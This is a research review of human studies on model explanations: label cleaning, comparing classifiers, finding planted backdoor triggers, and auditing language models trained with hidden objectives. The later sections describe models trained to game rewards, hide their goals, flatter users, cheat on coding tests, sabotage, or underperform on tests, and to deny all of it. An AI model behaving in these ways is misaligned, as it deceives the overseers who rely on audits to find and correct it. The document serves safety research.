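If attribution maps look the same for correct and incorrect labels, training examples may be better at exposing labelling errors. CINCER, for instance, shows an annotator a suspicious example beside a training example that conflicts with it. There is some evidence on how people react to such examples, but it comes from people judging a model's mistakes rather than cleaning data.

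Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed people handwritten digits with the labels that a classifier had given them. Participants rated how correct each label was, from 1 to 5. One group saw three similar training images that explained the label. If the model had called a 6 a 0, for example, they saw training images labelled "0" that looked like sixes. The comparison group saw three unrelated digits. These are the average ratings for the wrong labels:

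| Experiment | Participants | With similar examples | With unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 165 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Second | 184 | 1.40 | 1.24 |

The similar examples made wrong labels seem more correct in both experiments, and the differences were statistically significant. Ratings of correct labels did not change reliably. Ford and colleagues suggest that the examples showed people that the model was working consistently but had learned from mislabelled data.

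The effect was small, and people who were given examples still thought the wrong labels were wrong. The examples didn't affect general trust in the classifier, but seeing more errors lowered it. In the first experiment, people who saw errors in 30% or 60% of cases trusted the classifier significantly less than those who saw errors in 3% of cases.

Frequent errors seemed to make people more lenient about each one. The average rating of wrong labels was 1.23 when 3% of the labels were wrong and 1.93 when 30% were. This could matter for a reviewer who checks a ranked list of suspicious examples, because many of the labels near the top are wrong. But participants saw about 30 digits each, so the rating in the 3% group is based on a single wrong label. The difference may come from that digit rather than the frequency of errors.

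The most useful response to such an example, like a 6 labelled "0", is to notice that the training label is wrong and correct it. Ford and colleagues didn't test whether people do this, because they asked only about the new digit. Their result does suggest that a cleaning tool should not show examples from the predicted class alone. If it also showed the most similar training images with other labels, a reviewer would have evidence for and against the predicted label.

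Practitioners may rarely use such tools. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed six developers and four users of machine-learning systems in fields such as healthcare and recruitment. None of the ten used training-data attribution, and they were generally unfamiliar with it. Yet the developers spent much of their time on data, and some checked it before the model when something went wrong.

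Researchers' tests of training-data attribution only partly match what the developers wanted from it. One developer thought of mislabelled examples as important training data. Others were interested in examples unlike the rest of the data or close to the boundary between two classes. One doubted that a single example would be informative in a large data set and preferred to see groups of examples. The developers also described problems that tests with flipped labels don't cover, such as missing data, dates in the wrong format and data that had changed since training.

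The users had different needs. People who worked with chatbots wanted examples that would help them ask better questions. A doctor wanted to see cases similar to the patient's to judge how far to trust a prediction, but had hardly any time to look at explanations. Several developers used only ready-made explanation tools, so they would be unlikely to use a method that needs custom code for gradients and Hessians. The interviewers recruited people they knew, so these ten may not be typical, but their answers help explain why good results on benchmarks haven't led to wider use.

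### Choosing between two models

An engineer may find it easier to tell which of two models is better than to judge either on its own. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME helped people choose the sounder of two newsgroup classifiers. The difference was easy to see because the faulty one relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting".

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether explanations still help when the difference is less obvious. They used three language models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. The first was good and the second was about 20 points worse on the standard accuracy measure for this task. The third followed a crude rule, which was to find the last word of the question in the passage and give it as the answer. Participants saw the ten words that mattered most to each of two models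 and chose the one that they thought would perform better:

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good model and crude rule | 89% | 95% |
| Good model and mediocre model | 85% | 52% |

With integrated gradients, people almost always recognised the crude rule but did no better than guessing when the alternative was a mediocre model. They often complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues attribute the difference to belief bias, the tendency to judge something by whether it fits one's existing beliefs. People can quickly reject a model that highlights absurd words, but this shortcut fails when both models highlight fairly sensible ones. Anyone who had tested only the comparison with the crude rule would have concluded that integrated gradients was at least as good as the plain gradient.

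LIME scored low in a related study even though the two models were very different. Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, used digit classifiers with accuracies of 99.9% and 60.2%. They showed 37 people with quantitative backgrounds a digit, the two predictions and an explanation from each classifier. Participants had to identify which classifier had made which prediction. They were right 43.5% of the time with LIME and 58.9% with the researchers' own method, which shows progressively smaller parts of the digit that are still enough for the same prediction. Random guessing would be right half of the time, but participants could also answer "cannot tell" and often did for LIME.

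Such results may occur because existing attribution methods produce poor maps. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, designed an idealised map to test this. It followed simple rules, so most test pictures with the same right answer had the same highlighting pattern. If people could not benefit from this map, better attribution methods would be unlikely to help them.

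The participants had experience in machine learning and compared two classifiers that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had learned from correct data, and the other from pictures in which cars, vans and trucks were labeled positive, which made it a car detector. Participants studied 32 examples with both models' predictions, then chose the better model for individual pictures and for different uses. Some saw the maps only while studying the examples, and others also saw them during the test.

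| Map | Only with the examples | With the examples and the test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Idealised map | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without a map chose correctly 67.8% of the time. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the six results, including the one for the idealised map, differed significantly from this rate.

The study was too small to show that the maps were useless. The published percentages and margins of error fit groups of only five to seven people. By a rough calculation, a gain in accuracy would have had to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. The gains of 8 points for the idealised map and 12 for SmoothGrad could be real, as could the 19-point loss when people saw SmoothGrad throughout.

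Im and colleagues also report that the idealised map helped people describe the models. When asked how the two models differed, 41.7% of those who saw the map mentioned the false alarms on cars, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no map. Given the group sizes, these percentages probably represent five people out of twelve and one out of six. If the map had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would still occur about 30% of the time.

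The evidence that maps can distract people is stronger. In another task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. The simplest pattern was that pictures without a train or bus kept their negative label. Of the people who saw no map, 83.3% described this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM. The groups were small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Some participants who saw GradCAM maps came up with elaborate theories instead, for example that the model had trouble with vehicles seen from certain angles.

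### Why explanations help in some experiments

The type of question makes a large difference. An explanation contains information about the model, so it should be most useful for predicting what the model will do. González and colleagues tested this with 123 people, who had to guess which words the model would select as its answer. Some of the passages contained a distractor sentence, an adversarial addition that misleads models but not people. The table shows how often participants guessed the model's answer:

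| Model | Passage | No explanation | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule | Ordinary | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Crude rule | With distractor | 12% | 72% | 63% |
| Good model | Ordinary | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model | With distractor | 38% | 49% | 52% |

Without explanations, people guessed the right answer to the question far more often than the answer the crude model gave, even though they saw the model's answer after every guess. The explanations helped them recognise that the model was doing something other than finding the right answer. Part of the improvement may be less meaningful, because the highlighted words could include the model's answer and so reveal it. The smaller gains for the good model on adversarial passages suggest that explanations are less helpful when a usually reliable model makes an unexpected mistake.

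Judging whether a prediction is correct also requires knowledge of the subject. A map can show that a classifier used a dog's head, but it doesn't show which breed has that head. This helps explain why people did better with everyday objects than with dog breeds. Similarly, people could use LIME to recognize "Posting" as a bad clue only because they already knew that the word has nothing to do with religion.

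But explanations don't always help experts make better decisions. Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment in which professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases. The analysts saw the details of each purchase and a score from a fraud-detection model, and some also saw explanations from LIME, SHAP or a method for decision trees. None of the explanations improved their decisions compared with the score alone.

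The choice of comparison group therefore matters too. In the fraud experiment, explanations had to help experienced analysts who could already use the purchase details and the model's score. The husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues was a less demanding test, with no separate comparison group. In a test like that, an explanation can look useful even if it adds nothing to what a competent engineer would learn from the model's errors.

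People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In another experiment that Chen and Talwalkar describe, participants had to find the article that matched a summary, a task that stood in for matching research papers with reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from general explanation methods found them helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the matching model's score. In one case, SHAP did not clearly highlight the detail about rising river levels that distinguished the right article from the others.

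The researchers then tried highlighting the phrases that the summary and the article shared. Participants made better decisions with these highlights than with the score alone or the general explanation methods, even though the highlights don't explain the model.

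## What happens when people search for hidden triggers and behaviours

In many experiments on explanations, people could judge a model without the explanation. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants rejected most of the faulty models because they saw the models mislabel dogs. People searching for a planted trigger can't rely on such mistakes, because a backdoored classifier's test results look normal. The researcher who planted the trigger knows the answer, so they can score each guess as right or wrong. The searcher usually has only the finished model, so they can't use methods that find poisoned images in a training set.

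### Fifteen people and fifty classifiers

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, asked 15 people to decide which of 50 image classifiers contained a backdoor. The classifiers came from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned models for testing defences. The participants knew the basics of machine learning but were not familiar with backdoors. They first saw ten other classifiers with the right answers. Each group of five then used a different kind of explanation:

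| Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps of clean pictures | 52% |
| Adversarial examples of the classifier | 68% |
| Adversarial examples of a smoothed version of the classifier | 89% |

The saliency maps helped little because the clean pictures didn't contain the trigger. Adversarial examples can reveal a trigger even when no available picture contains it, because an attack searches for any change that alters the label, and adding the trigger is one such change. In an ordinary classifier, though, the attack usually finds a faint pattern that looks like noise to a person.

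Smoothing makes such patterns useless to the attack. If f is the original classifier, D a program that removes noise from pictures, and δ random noise, the smoothed classifier chooses the class c with the highest value of

P(f(D(x + δ)) = c)

It adds noise to many copies of a picture, cleans them up, classifies them and takes the most common answer. An alteration has to work on most of the copies to change that answer, so the attack averages the gradients across copies. If a pixel's gradients on four noisy copies are 5, −4, 3 and −4, they average 0 and the attack leaves the pixel alone. If they are 2, 1, 2 and 3, they average 2 and the attack changes the pixel.

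The patterns that survive the averaging tend to be large and visible. In a clean classifier, they look like features of another class. In a poisoned one, Sun and colleagues found dense spots of colour that mostly matched the trigger's. Using noise without the cleaning step produced no obvious pattern, probably because the original classifier had never learned to handle noisy pictures.

Each group had only five people, so the percentages are very rough. If one person in the best group had guessed at random while the others scored 89%, the average would have dropped by about eight points. That is much less than the 21-point gap between the two kinds of adversarial example, so one unusual participant probably doesn't explain it. The comparison with saliency maps is less fair, because the other two groups also had an interactive tool for testing whether a suspicious pattern changed the classifier's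 predictions. Some of their advantage may come from that tool.

The task was also easier than many real searches. Sun and colleagues used the simplest round of TrojAI, and their method does not directly apply to triggers that aren't patches, such as filters. When they tried a black-and-white trigger on pictures of pandas, there was no clear spot of colour.

### Twelve triggers in one classifier

Casper and colleagues tested many more explanation methods, but on a narrower question. They asked people to identify the triggers in the classifier with twelve backdoors, one of which was the smiley-face patch. The triggers were of three types:

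| Type | What sets it off | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A clownfish makes the label "albatross" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | Elephant skin makes the label "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is already in the image | A fork makes the label "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any picture, and the other half worked on only one class. A green star, for example, made the model label wallets as orangutans but was not supposed to affect other classes. To teach the model this distinction, the researchers also put the star on pictures of other classes without changing their labels.

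Of the 16 attribution methods tested on pictures with a patch, only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and measures how the output changes. It has known problems with very small features, very large features and combinations of features.

The main experiment tested nine feature-synthesis methods, which don't need a picture with the trigger:

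- **Feature visualisation.** Four versions adjusted a picture to activate either the target class's output or neurons inside the network.
- **TABOR.** This method was designed to reconstruct small, localised triggers.
- **Adversarial patches.** The program adjusted the pixels of a patch until it produced the target label on many pictures.
- **Robust feature-level adversaries.** Two versions used an image generator to make the patches, so the results looked more like real objects.
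- **SNAFUE.** This method made synthetic patches, then searched 265,457 existing images for those that produced similar activations in the classifier.

Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people. A separate group of 100 saw the results of each of the nine methods, and another 100 saw the results of all nine together. For each trigger, participants looked at ten images per method and chose from eight possible answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

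None of the nine methods helped people find the right trigger more than half the time. SNAFUE, one version of feature visualisation and the two methods that use an image generator did best on average. TABOR and the versions of feature visualisation that built images from wave patterns did worst. Looking at neurons inside the network was less helpful than looking at the output for the target class, perhaps because a trigger activates several neurons together and many of the other patterns were irrelevant. People who saw all nine sets of images did slightly better than those who saw the best single set, but the difference was not statistically significant.

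Some methods revealed some of the patch and natural-feature triggers, but no method generally helped people recognise the style triggers. The styles worked at least 82% of the time, so the failure was not due to the model learning them badly. Several of the methods produce a patch, which is a poor way to show a texture that covers a whole picture.

The survey probably makes the methods look more useful than they would be in a real search. Participants only had to recognise the trigger among eight options, while an engineer would have to identify it without a list. The researchers also gave each method the target class. The classifier had 1,000 classes, so an engineer who didn't know the target would have to look through 10,000 images per method, and the images for most classes would show no trigger.

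### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports how other research groups did on the same task in a competition for a conference on machine-learning security. They had to beat a success rate of 49%, which, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, was how well 100 people did on the twelve multiple-choice questions. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each trigger, and the organisers surveyed another 100 people about each set.

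Yun's team set a record with an improved version of one of the image-generator methods. Moore's team came second with a method that describes a synthetic trigger in words and then uses the description to generate a clearer image. Nicolson came third with a list of words for each class, and Tagade and Rumbelow came fourth with synthetic images.

The competition also had a part without multiple-choice options. The classifier contained four more natural-feature triggers that the organisers had kept secret, and entrants had to name them by any means they liked. These were their guesses:

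| Entrant | Spoon (makes "lawn mower") | Carrot (makes "drum") | Chair (makes "coho salmon") | Potted plant (makes "punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore's team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen (using SNAFUE) | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

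For some of the wrong guesses, the method had probably found an ordinary association instead of the planted one. Barrels look like drums, for example, and boxing gloves often appear near punching bags. The two entrants who found all four triggers both compared the faulty classifier with a clean one. Nicolson, for instance, measured how strongly each classifier responded to a list of concepts and kept the concepts that affected only the faulty one. This comparison works only if the engineer has a clean model of a similar kind.

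Naming a trigger without options is better evidence than choosing one from a list, but the people who did it were specialists using their own methods. Casper and colleagues conclude that, across the survey and the competition, several methods had helped people find every patch and natural feature trigger, but not the style triggers. They suggest that current methods can't show styles clearly, or that crowd workers can't recognise them.

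### Auditing language models

A language model's hidden fault may be a tendency rather than a response to one trigger. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have such a tendency and another group tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and not to reveal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective without being told what to look for.

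Four teams are too few to show which tools determined the results. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, points out that auditors differ in skill and can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is nearly impossible. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which questioning the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

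Researchers can repeat a game as often as they like if a language model does the searching. Anthropic built an investigator agent, a language model that plans its own search and uses tools, and had it play Marks and colleagues' game. The agent could chat with the model being investigated, search its training data and examine its internals. In one case, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

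The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often became fixed on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, roughly 43% of groups of just four would include at least one success. With many agents, the right answer was therefore probably among the findings more often than the combined system identified it.

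Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. This is some of the best evidence that explanation methods can help with an audit, but it comes from one model. Anthropic also used that game to develop the agent, so the agent may be unusually well suited to it.

### Whether better tools led to better audits

AuditBench tests the same idea on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task.

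They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good answers alone or those examples plus penalties for confessing. This gave four versions of each behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any of them was right. With 16 runs for every model and set of tools, the experiment included over 11,000 investigations. These are some of the results:

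| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
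| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a helper model to write many varied prompts, then show the investigating agent the responses. They don't explain the internals of the model under investigation. Without the helper model, the same methods gave no improvement, because the agent had to think of good prompts itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

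Five tools, including a sparse autoencoder and two kinds of steering, used the target's activations. On models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned from documents, but made almost no difference if it had learned from conversations. When the researchers had penalised confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. A developer who tested the tools only on the first group of models would have concluded that they were helpful in general.

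The sparse autoencoder did help in one case. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed active features for regulation and criticism of government. But the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that used a helper model.

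Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator discovers. The gap can arise when investigators fail to use a tool or get distracted. Investigators with summaries from Petri questioned the target about a third as often as those without them. They were better at noticing that a model gave in to users who were wrong (41 successes in 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries) but worse at noticing a strong concern for animal welfare (37 successes, compared with 60).

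Investigators also failed to reach the right hypothesis when they had correct evidence. For the model that cheated on programming tasks, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check whether the model had written its answers to fit the tests.

Other internal tools might do better. The ones tested did not include crosscoders or the activation differences that helped the investigator in the experiment by Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues. A stronger investigator might also make better use of the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

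AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. An investigator who always makes ten guesses would also make ten about a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test that included harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two harmless ones. Random yes-or-no guesses would get all five right only about 3% of the time. However, the saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage, so the test gives little evidence about whether auditors can catch models that conceal a fault.

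### How well planted faults represent natural ones

Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output. Narrow training may likewise leave clear traces in a language model, while a natural fault could develop from many kinds of data and affect the model less distinctly. People searching in these experiments also know that there is a fault, whereas an engineer examining a new model doesn't know how many faults it has, if any.

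In other respects, planted faults can be harder to find than natural ones. Most natural faults have not been deliberately hidden, whereas the AuditBench models were trained not to confess to theirs. If a natural fault appears often in normal use, an engineer can find it by reading the model's outputs and may not need an explanation method.

The natural-feature triggers are probably the planted faults most like ordinary ones. A classifier that labels pictures of forks as cicadas has learned much the same kind of association as one that connects forks with food. The triggers also worked less than half of the time, just as an ordinary fault may affect only some predictions. People found these triggers in the competition, which is encouraging, although they had been told which labels to investigate.

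Researchers can also search for faults that nobody planted, but they can't know how many they have missed. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to search for such faults in another ImageNet classifier. Pasting a picture of a cat onto photocopiers made the classifier call them printers, and pictures of young children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. Casper and colleagues suggest that biases in the training data caused some of these errors.

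Across 5,000 pairs of similar classes, only 6.9% of the natural patches worked on at least half of the pictures, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the target class. The researchers then tried to make the model mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, an error that could matter in a car that has to recognise pedestrians. Only one patch in 1,000 worked that often. The experiment shows that feature synthesis can help find real faults, but not that engineers find more of them this way than by studying the model's ordinary mistakes.

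In its audit of the language model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used an automated agent that flagged several behaviours the company later described publicly. The agent had earlier found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models, but that rate may not apply to Claude Opus 4, whose faults could be of different kinds. The agent worked by holding hundreds of conversations, so its findings are not evidence for tools that examine a model's internals.

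Backdoor researchers also avoid assuming that results for planted faults apply to natural ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) separately examines how well detectors work on natural trojans.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of internal tools on natural behaviour. It used an automated system to find unexpected behaviour in language models and then edited the prompts to see what had caused it. Agents had to predict the results of these edits, and those with tools for reading activations did no better than those who only read the conversation. The tools could still help people search for hidden faults, which is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit. But an engineer who has already found strange behaviour can often edit the prompt and see what changes, without using an explanation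 method.
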